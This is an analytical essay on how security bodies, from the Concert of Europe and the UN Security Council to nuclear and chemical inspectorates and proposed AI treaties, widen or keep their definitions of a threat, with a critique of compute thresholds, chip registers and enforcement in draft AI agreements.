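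The eastern powers' campaign against revolution may have helped too. As Müller notes, unrest in a small country can draw rival powers into a struggle for influence there. If one power ends the unrest quickly with the others' consent, they have less to fight over. This argument is most convincing for Hungary, because Austria's collapse would have tempted several powers to seize territory in central Europe.

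The interventions also caused quarrels. France occupied Ancona in 1832 because Austrian troops were in the Papal States. Slantchev suggests that Russia's rescue of Austria in 1849, the largest of these interventions, may have led Nicholas to expect Austrian support when he sent troops into the Danubian principalities in 1853. Austria made him withdraw them instead. If Slantchev is right, the 1849 intervention contributed to the Crimean War, which ended the long peace.

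The interventions probably did little to keep the peace. Rendall examines four of the most dangerous crises between 1814 and 1848: Poland and Saxony, Greece, Belgium, and Syria in 1840, when France backed the governor of Egypt against the sultan and the other four powers. No foreign army kept the peace in these crises by restoring a king whom revolutionaries had overthrown. In Greece and Belgium, the great powers avoided war with each other by letting a revolution succeed on terms they could all accept. If Nicholas had marched into Belgium, he might well have started the general war that the doctrine was supposed to prevent.

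The powers promised to take no territory when they intervened for the Greeks and again when they separated Belgium from the Netherlands. The eastern powers had made the same promise about Naples at Troppau. This promise probably did more for peace than the eastern powers' claim to a right of intervention, because it gave the other powers less reason to resist.

### What the split with Britain changed

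Müller writes that Britain finally prevailed in 1823 and that intervention against popular uprisings was not a common goal of the Concert. This is true of the five powers as a group, which never endorsed the Troppau doctrine. But Austria, Prussia and Russia continued to act on similar principles in Italy and central Europe, where their armies could go and Britain would not fight.

Within that region, Austria, Prussia and Russia went further than before, first in the Treaty of Berlin and then in Cracow, a free city under the Vienna settlement. They used a rising there in 1846 to abolish the state, which Austria annexed with Russian and Prussian consent. Britain and France protested that this broke the Vienna treaties.

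Britain's absence may have made this easier, because in 1833 the eastern powers negotiated among themselves, with no British representative there to object as Stewart had at Troppau. The split stopped the doctrine from becoming a rule for all of Europe, but left three like-minded governments to decide what counted as a threat in their own part of the continent.

The doctrine lost its force when those governments fell out over the Crimean War. Russia, defeated and resentful of Austria, no longer had much interest in defending the settlement of 1815. In 1859 France and Piedmont drove the Austrians out of Lombardy. The next year Giuseppe Garibaldi's volunteers took Naples from King Ferdinand's great-grandson, and no great power sent an army to restore him.

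## How later security bodies widened or kept their definition of threat

The eastern powers are only one case, so they cannot show whether security bodies tend to widen their definition of threat. Since 1945 governments have created permanent bodies with written mandates, which make better comparisons. The UN Security Council may act on any threat to the peace, and it has come to interpret that phrase much more broadly. The inspectors who check compliance with the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties have technical mandates, which they have mostly extended only to new ways of making the same weapons.

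### An undefined trigger

Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Security Council must find a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression" before it can impose sanctions or authorise force. The Charter does not define these terms, whereas the allies of 1815 had at least named three events in France as threats. When the great powers drafted their proposals at Dumbarton Oaks in 1944, they agreed not to define a threat and to let the Council decide case by case. They also dropped a proposal to link the finding to a failed attempt to settle a dispute, because it would have limited the Council's discretion (Pobjie 2021, *COVID-19 and the Scope of the UN Security Council's Mandate*).

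A finding needs votes from nine of the Council's fifteen members and fails if any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) votes against it. All UN members promise in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions, so a government that joins agrees in advance to whatever the Council later calls a threat.

Article 2(7) of the UN Charter forbids the UN to intervene in essentially domestic matters, except through enforcement action against a threat to the peace. The Charter therefore contains Castlereagh's distinction between internal affairs and danger to others, but the Security Council decides what counts as a threat. In 1995 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, in a ruling Pobjie quotes, called a threat to the peace "more of a political concept" than a legal one, though it held that the Council must respect the UN's purposes and principles.

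### Repression in Iraq

The UN's founders thought of threats mainly as armies crossing borders. The Security Council went further in the 1960s, when it acted against white minority rule in Southern Rhodesia. In the spring of 1991 Saddam Hussein's government, just defeated in the Gulf War, crushed risings by Iraqi Kurds and Shia, and huge numbers of people fled towards Turkey and Iran.

In *Security Council resolution 688 (1991)*, adopted on 5 April, the Council condemned the repression, "the consequences of which threaten international peace and security in the region". The consequences it named were refugees at the frontiers and cross-border incursions. It demanded that Iraq end the repression and admit aid organisations, while reaffirming Iraq's sovereignty and recalling Article 2(7). Ten members voted in favour. Cuba, Yemen and Zimbabwe voted against, and China and India abstained.

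This widened the Council's reach without changing its purpose, because repression counted as a threat only if it affected other countries. The evidence was also much better than the allies had for Naples in 1820, since the refugees were already at the border and the Council did not have to rely on prediction. But severe repression nearly always drives people abroad, so the same reasoning would apply to a great many governments.

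The Council did not invoke Chapter VII, the Charter's enforcement chapter, or authorise force. Britain, France and the United States still cited the resolution when they sent aircraft to patrol northern Iraq. In 1823, France had similarly relied on the allies' political backing for an invasion they had not ordered.

The Council soon relied less on effects across borders. In January 1992 its president declared that instability in the "economic, social, humanitarian and ecological fields" had become a threat to peace and security. That December it authorised an American-led force for Somalia and described the "magnitude of the human tragedy" there as the threat. Pobjie sets out two ways to read such decisions. Either the Council still wants to prevent war but now sees more causes of it, or it now counts people's safety and rights as part of peace. The first would widen the Council's reach and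 the second its purpose. Somalia looks like the second, because the Council treated the suffering itself as the threat.

### Terrorism and Resolution 1373

The UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1373 on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington. The meeting lasted from 10.50 to 10.53 p.m., according to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001), which prints the resolution's text.

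In the preamble, the Council's members declared that the attacks, "like any act of international terrorism", threatened international peace and security. Acting under Chapter VII, they ordered all states to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets, refuse them safe haven and control their borders. Every state had to report to a new committee within 90 days. The Council had previously imposed sanctions on particular governments for supporting terrorists, but now it was in effect legislating for all states.

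The founders of the UN would probably have recognised the attacks as a threat to the peace. Foreigners had killed thousands of people, and the United States went to war in Afghanistan nine days after the vote. To that extent the Council widened its reach but not its purpose. But "any act" includes a small bombing that could never start a war, and by covering such acts the Council widened its purpose too. The resolution also lacks a definition of terrorism, so each government could apply the new rules to the people it called terrorists.

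By 2001 the Security Council had moved from judging particular events to condemning a whole class of them, the same step Castlereagh had objected to in the Troppau doctrine of 1820. The UN guide *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace* separates country-specific situations from "potential or generic threats" such as terrorism. Unlike the Troppau doctrine, the Council's 2001 resolution did not divide the great powers. One likely reason is that no government on the Council saw itself as a target, whereas Britain's monarchy in 1820 owed its title to a revolution.

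### Resolution 1540 and weapons in private hands

On 28 April 2004 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, again under Chapter VII. It required every state to outlaw the making, acquisition or use of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by non-state actors, and to guard related materials and control their export. France said in the debate that trafficking networks had made it more likely that such weapons would fall into the wrong hands. The older treaties dealt mainly with governments, and the Council addressed this gap by widening its reach to other actors who could cause the same danger.

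The way the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 caused more unease than the resolution's aim. According to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, the five permanent members discussed an American draft among themselves for months before the ten elected members saw it. Pakistan voted for the resolution, but its ambassador, Munir Akram, said that the Council could not legislate for the world. The United Nations' *Security Council Decides All States Shall Act to Prevent Proliferation* (2004) summarises his speech, in which he also argued that a body of fifteen states was not representative and could not enforce the obligations of five members who held both nuclear weapons and a veto. Castlereagh had made much the same point in 1820 when he asked the eastern powers whether they would accept having their own rule applied to them.

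Several members had insisted on limits, and the resolution contains some. Under paragraph 11, nothing in it changes states' rights and duties under the weapons treaties or the inspectors' responsibilities. The Council also set up its monitoring committee for "no longer than two years", but has renewed it repeatedly, most recently until 2032.

### Ebola and Resolution 2177

In September 2014 Ebola was spreading through Liberia, Guinea and Sierra Leone, and cases were doubling every three weeks. On 18 September the UN Security Council unanimously declared that the "unprecedented extent" of the outbreak was a threat to international peace and security. The United Nations' *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)* (2014) reports that the resolution had 130 co-sponsors, the most ever, though The Global Observatory counts 134.

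The Council had approached disease cautiously before, discussing HIV in 2000 mainly as a danger to peacekeepers. In the Ebola resolution it still linked the outbreak to conflict, warning that it might lead to unrest and undo the gains of peacebuilding. One scholar cited by Pobjie therefore thinks the Council was responding to the political consequences and not to the disease. Pobjie reads the resolution as treating the disease itself as the threat, which fits its wording better. This widened the Council's purpose considerably, since it was not founded to fight disease.

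But the Council only encouraged the three governments to speed up diagnosis and treatment, urged others to send doctors and equipment, and called on them to lift travel restrictions. The presidents of the three countries had asked for help in a letter of 29 August. The Council did not cite Chapter VII, and Pobjie argues that it was not making an Article 39 finding. In this view, a "threat to international peace and security" is a broader category than a "threat to the peace", and finding one does not by itself allow the Council to impose sanctions or authorise force.

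That distinction is hard to rely on. The Council also used the longer phrase in the terrorism and weapons resolutions, which it adopted under Chapter VII, and Pobjie acknowledges other such cases. Whether the Council invokes Chapter VII is a better guide to what it may do than which phrase it uses. Even that may not be a firm boundary, because Pobjie also argues that the Council can issue some binding orders without a Chapter VII finding, though it cannot order sanctions or force without one.

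### What the veto stops

In January 2007 Britain and the United States proposed a Security Council resolution calling on Myanmar's military government to free political prisoners and allow parties to operate. UN News' *China and Russia veto US/UK-backed Security Council draft resolution on Myanmar* reports nine votes in favour, three against and three abstentions. China and Russia vetoed the resolution, and South Africa also voted no. China's representative said that this was an internal affair which threatened nobody outside the country and, according to the United Nations summary, that many other countries had similar problems. If Myanmar's problems justified action by the Council, the problems of those countries might justify it too.

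In December 2021 Ireland and Niger proposed a Security Council resolution to make climate risk a central part of the UN's work on preventing conflict. Twelve members voted for the draft, but Russia vetoed it. India also voted against, and China abstained. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk*, Niger's ambassador asked why the Council could not act on climate when it had passed a resolution on COVID-19. Each extension of the Council's role can in this way become an argument for the next, even if no one intended it to.

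VOA reported that Russia's ambassador objected to a "generic, automatic connection" between climate change and security. India complained that the draft would hand the subject to a body that did not work by consensus or reflect the interests of developing countries. But as PBS noted, the Council had already mentioned the destabilising effects of warming in resolutions on particular places, including Iraq and several African countries. The veto stopped the Council from adopting a general rule but left it free to consider climate where it seemed relevant, a result Castlereagh would have approved of.

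A permanent member can use the veto for any reason. Al-Jbori (2026), in *Is there a credibility gap at the heart of the UN Charter?*, argues that findings under Article 39 follow the interests of the veto holders more than the facts. Al-Jbori overstates this in writing that the Council never agreed that Syria met the threshold, since in 2013 it called the use of chemical weapons there a threat to international peace and security. The argument is stronger for Ukraine, because Russia could veto any finding against itself even though its invasion was the kind of attack the founders had most wanted to stop. So the veto restrains the definition of threat unevenly, since it blocked a modest text on climate planning but also shields the five states that could do the most harm.

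States can still use force when another power withholds its consent. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia without authorization from the UN Security Council because Russia and China would have vetoed it. Similarly, Britain's refusal to join the Troppau Protocol had not stopped Austria from marching on Naples.

### Nuclear inspection after Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections to verify that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. In practice, until the 1990s, inspectors mostly counted the material that governments had declared at declared sites.

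Inspections of declared nuclear material failed to reveal Iraq's weapons programme. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited its declared fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Elsewhere on the same site, Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb. The agency uncovered the programme only in 1991, after the Gulf War, when the Security Council had forced Iraq to open any site the inspectors wanted to see.

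The agency already had the right to request special inspections at undeclared places. When it asked North Korea for one in 1993, North Korea refused and announced it was leaving the treaty. The agency's board of governors concluded that inspectors needed more information and easier access as a matter of routine, and in May 1997 it approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol.

Besides its nuclear material, a state that accepts the protocol must declare its uranium mines, research on the fuel cycle even where no nuclear material is involved, factories that make items such as centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places and take samples that may reveal traces of secret work. They usually give 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. The state may limit what they see, for example to protect commercial secrets, but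 must still help them settle the question that prompted the visit.

This greatly extended the inspectors' reach but did not change their purpose. A centrifuge workshop matters because someone could use its products to make bomb material. The inspectors gained no right to examine a country's conventional weapons or its treatment of dissidents.

States must accept the protocol one by one. More than 140 had done so by 2025, but Brazil and Egypt had long declined. Iran applied it provisionally from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021, and stopped both times during a dispute over its programme. A rule that depends on consent is weakest against the governments that most worry the others. The protocol does allow one kind of change without a new signature. The board can amend the lists of equipment and activities on expert advice, and the amendments take effect after four months.

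### Chemicals, lists and purposes

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines chemical weapons broadly enough to cover poisons that haven't been invented yet. Under Article II, toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them count as chemical weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose and their types and quantities fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement.

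The convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors routinely check. Schedule 1 contains substances with little peaceful use, such as sarin, and the other two contain chemicals that industry uses more widely. Chlorine is on none of the lists because factories use it very widely, but the convention still forbids using it to kill people. Inspectors could therefore treat chlorine attacks in Syria as violations without a change to the treaty.

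Changing the lists is fairly easy. A state proposes a change, the director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) evaluates it, and the executive council makes a recommendation. If the council favours the change and no state objects within 90 days, the change is approved and binds every member 180 days later. If a state objects, the conference of all members decides, by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus. Changing the main articles is much harder. A majority of all members must vote in favour with none against, and every state that voted in favour must then ratify the change.

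Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention first added chemicals to its lists after someone used a Novichok nerve agent against the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in 2018. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States made one proposal and Russia another. The conference adopted both by consensus in November 2019. Article II already made it illegal to use Novichoks as weapons, so the new entries affected declarations and inspections but did not change the definition of a chemical weapon.

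However, the OPCW has taken on a new task by majority vote. After Russia blocked the renewal of a joint UN and OPCW investigation into who was using chemical weapons in Syria, the convention's members voted 82 to 24 in June 2018 to let the OPCW name the perpetrators itself. Russia protested that this was the Security Council's job. The OPCW still dealt only with chemical weapons, but its job now included establishing who had used them, not only whether they had been used.

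### What separates the two kinds of mandate

| | Article 39 | Additional Protocol | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the wording leaves open | What threatens peace | Where secret nuclear work may be happening | Which chemicals someone may use as a weapon |
| Who can extend it | Nine of the Council's fifteen members, if no permanent member objects | The board for the lists; each state for anything more | The members, by a quick procedure for the lists and a slow one for the articles |
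| Who can refuse | A permanent member | Any state, by not joining | Any state can object to a new listing, but the others can outvote it |
| Force behind it | Sanctions, and any troops that members offer | None of its own | None of its own |

Broad wording does not necessarily lead a body to widen its purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers poisons that nobody has invented yet, but it is specific about the harm it aims to prevent, which is poisoning. By contrast, the meaning of "peace" in Article 39 of the UN Charter can change from the absence of war to the absence of misery, and when it does, the Security Council's purpose changes too.

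Consent seems to matter too. The IAEA could not have used the Additional Protocol to pursue an unrelated aim without persuading each state to sign up to it. The OPCW, where a majority can outvote the rest, took on a contested new task. This suggests that requiring each state's consent does more to stop a body widening its mandate than technical wording does, though the evidence comes from only two organisations and one vote.

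The two technical bodies have no armies or sanctions of their own, and governments may be more willing to widen a definition of threat when nobody will use force under it. The Council's finding on Ebola fits this idea. So does a programme the IAEA started after 2001 to help states guard nuclear material against thieves and terrorists. It went beyond verifying what governments did with their material, but states could decline the help. Resolution 1373 does not fit, because it widened the Council's purpose and imposed binding duties on all states.

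A technical body with real force might not have kept its definition of threat so narrow, but governments have not been willing to create such a body. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control all dangerous nuclear activities and no veto would protect violators. Hatz (2025) reports in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that one explanation for the plan's failure is that the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to secure American dominance.

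The inspectors also depend on the Security Council. The IAEA reported Iran to it in 2006, and the Council then imposed sanctions. Perhaps the technical bodies can keep to narrow purposes because a body with a broader purpose can act on their reports. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) borrows from these technical bodies for AI. Anyone who does this for AI or another technology would need to decide which body would take the Council's role.

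### The extensions that never happened

All these comparisons are biased toward cases where a body widened its definition, because those usually produce a resolution, while refusals often leave no record. In 2020 Germany circulated a draft on climate and security, but according to The Wire it never put the text to a vote because China, Russia and the United States were hostile to it. The draft therefore does not appear in any list of vetoes. Other governments must have dropped similar ideas after a single conversation.

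The four resolutions on Iraq, terrorism, private weapons and Ebola are famous because they broke new ground. They show that the Council can widen its definition of threat, but not how often it does so when asked. To estimate that, a researcher would have to count the requests that failed, including those that diplomats never wrote down. The history of the Concert has the same problem, because historians have written far more about Troppau than about the allies' decision, a few months earlier, to leave Spain alone.

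Some security bodies close once they finish their work. In 1991 the Security Council created a special team to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. A successor took over in 1999, and by the mid-2000s it had trained inspectors but nothing left for them to inspect. Some experts wanted to make it a permanent force for use in other countries, but the Council closed it in June 2007.

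## How AI agreements and controls define the threat

No international body yet has the power to limit AI development, so we can't observe whether one would widen its definition of threat. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, a review essay on AI governance, calls the existing international response fragmented and "overwhelmingly non-binding". The nearest thing to an agreement since then is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries and ten companies signed it on 9 November 2026, but the United States and China did not. According to The Next Web (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the signers promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no common limits on risk.

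*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) explains why a stronger agreement is unlikely for now. The United States can regulate its own companies and gains little from a treaty that constrains them. China cannot accept inspectors who would need access to confidential model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Wilkinson and colleagues think only a crisis may change this, and want governments to have treaties ready, with red lines agreed in advance. Otherwise negotiators would have to define the danger in a hurry, and they would presumably define it differently after a financial crash than after a loss of control over an AI system.

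Researchers have already drafted such agreements in some detail, and the United States has begun to extend controls of its own.

### Why drafts limit training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers estimate it by multiplying the number of chips, the useful operations each chip performs per second and the training time. For example, 1,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would complete about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days.

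The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. The paper argues that it would be better to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and the agreement is meant to stop a dangerous model from being built at all. It therefore limits training compute, which inspectors can estimate in advance. Large training runs also need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which are hard to hide.

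Compute is therefore a rough proxy for danger. A large training run can produce a harmless model, and developers with better methods can produce a dangerous one using less compute.

### The thresholds and the chip register

The draft defines superintelligence narrowly, as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. But nobody knows how much training would produce such a system, so the draft also restricts activities that fall well short of producing one.

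| Training | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No report or approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | The developer's government reports the code and data in advance; American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run in writing; only listed techniques allowed |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited, apart from special exemptions |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ operations | Prohibited, apart from special exemptions |

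These limits are low. By mid-2025 developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level they expected to be dangerous, to leave a margin in case training methods improved.

The agreement goes further than the table suggests, because it provides that unauthorised development above the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A company that used 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train a translation model without permission would therefore be treated as trying to build something that could destroy humanity. One reason for this assumption is that inspectors can measure compute but not intentions. The agreement's technical body could exempt safe uses, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, but without an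 exemption, crossing the limit counts as a threat whatever the developer was trying to make.

The draft also requires governments to find and register chips. Within 120 days, they would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025) into a facility that inspectors can monitor. The register would list each cluster's location, chip types and serial numbers, and governments would update it at least every 90 days. They would need approval to move chips, and would have to count a broken chip as working until the technical body certified its destruction.

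Scher and colleagues set the threshold at 16 chips partly because a cluster of that size would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, even under fairly optimistic assumptions. They concede that the threshold might have to fall to eight chips. How long any threshold remains adequate depends on how quickly training methods improve.

### How better methods pull the limit down

Developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less compute. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate, that the compute needed falls to a third each year. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that it falls to about a sixth each year.

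Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations because its members think the resulting models would be too dangerous. With a sixfold gain each year, developers could train equally capable models after three years with 10²⁶ ÷ 6³ operations, or about 4.6 × 10²³. The members would have to lower the limit to that figure to keep out the same models. One chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second completes about 3.5 × 10²¹ in 100 days, which gives the number of chips a developer would need to reach the limit:

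| Years after the treaty | Limit with sixfold yearly gains | Chips needed for 100 days | Chips needed with threefold yearly gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,800 | 9,600 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 130 | 1,100 |

At the price implied by the draft's figures, about $31,000 a chip, 29,000 chips cost some $900 million and 130 cost about $4 million. At first the treaty would concern a few large companies and governments, but three years later it would also have to cover universities and medium-sized firms. Its reach would widen even though the members were still trying to prevent the same danger, and they would be inspecting many people whom nobody had in mind when the treaty was signed.

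A treaty with a fixed limit on training compute would soon miss the models it was meant to stop. The Chinese outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations each to train, and many took far less. These models included some of the most capable of the year, and a fixed limit of 10²⁶ operations would not have covered any of them.

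The example assumes that a given level of ability stays equally dangerous, but it might become less so if hospitals and power companies learn to defend themselves against AI-assisted attacks. Members could then safely allow in year three what they banned in year one. Scher and colleagues doubt that defences would keep up, because some attacks, such as those with biological weapons, may always be cheaper to carry out than to stop. They may be right about those attacks, but members should still have to show that the old danger remains before they lower the limit.

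### Limits on research

Scher and colleagues want to slow this fall in the limit by restricting the research that causes it. An unregistered cluster of 16 chips now needs two years to match a 10²⁴-operation model. With sixfold yearly gains, it would need only four months after one year and less than four days after three years. Even with threefold yearly gains, it would need less than a month after three years.

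The draft therefore restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread a training run across many small sites, better manufacturing of AI chips, and faster or more efficient chip designs. Some of this research would be illegal, and nobody could fund, teach or publish it. Governments would monitor the rest. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations to check compliance. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance AI's general abilities.

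The agreement limits chip design partly because more efficient chips use less electricity, which would make a secret data centre easier to hide. A chip designer could therefore break the rules by making inspection harder, without bringing anyone much closer to superintelligence. The limits still serve the agreement's original purpose, but indirectly, and the same argument could justify restricting almost any technology that helps people avoid inspection, including some kinds of encryption.

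Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea and want the restrictions to be as narrow as possible. They also leave room to extend them to other approaches to AI, such as brain-inspired systems, if those begin to look dangerous. That is sensible if the purpose is to prevent superintelligence by any route, but it means researchers could not tell from the treaty's text alone whether their work would stay legal.

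### Who could change the definitions

The United States and China would control nearly all of these definitions as the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus. The technical body could change the compute thresholds, the size of cluster that governments must register and the boundaries of restricted research, but either country could veto a change. In an emergency, the technical body's director-general could make such changes immediately, but they would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved them.

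The council could also amend the agreement, including the purposes of its articles, as soon as its members agreed. Other states could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they would have no vote. A government might join to prevent superintelligence, and the United States and China could later add another aim.

The consensus rule is a safeguard because both rivals would have to want a new restriction. It is weakest where their interests coincide. For example, both might want to keep advanced AI away from third countries and could describe this as a safety measure. The rule also protects existing restrictions, since either government could refuse to lift them.

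Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that AI changes too quickly for a treaty that needs everyone's approval for each new number. They also expect the two countries to dominate any agreement. They recognise that overzealous officials could impose misguided limits, so they give the council a veto.

### Force against violators and non-members

If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make a country give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. It could also recommend what the draft calls protective actions, which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres.

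A member could take protective action alone, without the council's permission, on "credible evidence" that someone was working towards superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or was about to. The action would have to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, the member would first have to try milder measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The draft forbids members to use such actions to take territory, change a regime or occupy a country permanently. They would have to state publicly what they were targeting and when they would stop.

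These are good limits on the purposes of force, but they do less to limit when a member may use it. The draft presumes that anyone above the compute limit is aiming at superintelligence, so each cut in the limit would also let members use force against more people. In the worked example, a right to bomb a data centre with 29,000 chips would within three years become a right to bomb one with 130. The proportionality requirement might rule out an actual strike, but the government considering the strike would be the first to judge that.

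The council would review each action afterwards, but because it decides by consensus, it apparently could not condemn an American or Chinese strike unless the government responsible agreed.

Members could use the same force against states that never joined. They would also normally refuse to sell those states AI chips or the machines that make them, although non-members might still be able to rent computing power in monitored data centres. A member could withdraw with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and it would remain subject to protective actions. Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so the right of self-defence applies whether or not a state has signed.

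If the claimed danger is real, the lack of consent is not a strong objection, because nobody needs an attacker's consent to defend themselves. The evidence is the weak point, because a count of operations shows only that someone has trained a large model. A government that destroyed a foreign data centre on that basis would be relying on a general belief that large models are dangerous.

### When the limits would end

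The draft has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting its restrictions once researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and strong controls on misuse are in place. They add that world leaders might also want to solve unemployment, concentrated power and international instability first.

This could widen the agreement's purpose without anyone changing a threshold. Governments that accepted the limits to prevent extinction might keep them to protect jobs. Scher and colleagues point out that a halt would also help with problems like job loss, and could attract supporters who do not fear an AI takeover. This broader coalition would be easier to assemble, but its members might never agree that the agreement had achieved its purpose.

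Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed several arms-control and environmental treaties and found that none sets criteria for ending the treaty entirely. Their termination clauses mostly cover a state that wants to leave early. Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members could not agree on these in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could also leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and members would need time to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

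Unlike the draft by Scher and colleagues, this plan would not let a disagreement keep the limits in force indefinitely. But companies that expected the agreement to end could spend its last year preparing a burst of new development. Finke also warns that people will try to manipulate any condition for relaxing the limits. Developers would try to satisfy it on paper, and others might try to keep the limits after the danger had passed. For instance, if the condition were a period without serious AI incidents, someone could stage an incident.

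Finke's conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and "catastrophic societal developments". The last category is loose enough to include most things a government might dislike about AI.

### Chips that enforce the rules

The rules could also be built into the chips. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the last of three reports on the idea, describes AI chips with an extra processor that can prove what the chip has been doing or block forbidden uses. Part of the report covers abuse of power, because whoever controls the rules on such chips could restrict computing around the world.

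The danger depends on what the processor can do. If it only proves how a chip was used, the owner can refuse to supply the proof, and governments gain no direct power to stop the use. If it enforces rules, governments can limit everyone's chips by changing those rules. The riskiest design requires an operating licence for each device, since an authority could then switch off a particular user's devices.

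For chips that enforce rules, Aarne and Petrie suggest that several major states should have to sign each update, so that any one of them could block it. Each update would expire after perhaps three months, and a majority could extend the existing rules if the states could not agree on new ones. The chips might always allow small computations and some uses that the authorities had previously approved as safe. Where chips needed a licence, one from any of several major states could be enough, so users would lose access only if all of those states refused.

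Requiring more signatures makes abuse harder, but it also slows legitimate changes. The state least worried about a risk would in effect decide whether to act on it. Smaller countries might get one collective vote, which is more than the draft by Scher and colleagues offers them.

The guaranteed minimum is the most useful of these protections because it limits what even a unanimous group of governments could do, but it would also be the first to come under pressure. In the worked example, the amount of computing that is clearly harmless shrinks every year, so a minimum that was safe when engineers built it into the chips might later be enough to train a dangerous model. Aarne and Petrie would like to permanently prevent some kinds of abusive rules, but concede that this may not be technically feasible.

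### The American rule on remote use of chips

Governments can extend their controls without a treaty. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries and use them over the internet. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent this.

According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a standard measure of chip power, or roughly 760 H100s by Scher and colleagues' figure for one chip. Linked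 data centres count together, and the rule also applies if an owner starts serving such customers after buying the chips. Data centres that already served them have 90 days to get a licence.

The rule clearly widens the reach of export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control agency that issued it, says in a press release that the aim is to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). This is a good argument, because a chip in Malaysia can do the same work for a company in Shanghai as one nearby, so a control on shipments alone would fail.

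The controls were originally meant to restrict more than weapons, however, so a purpose that broad in November 2026 would not be new. Morrison Foerster describes them as part of an effort to limit China's ability to develop advanced AI for both military and civilian use, in an economic as well as a military contest.

The rule also shows that a national control can reach other countries without their consent. It adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on, but exempts many transactions with American-owned companies. It also makes claims, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable, about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies.

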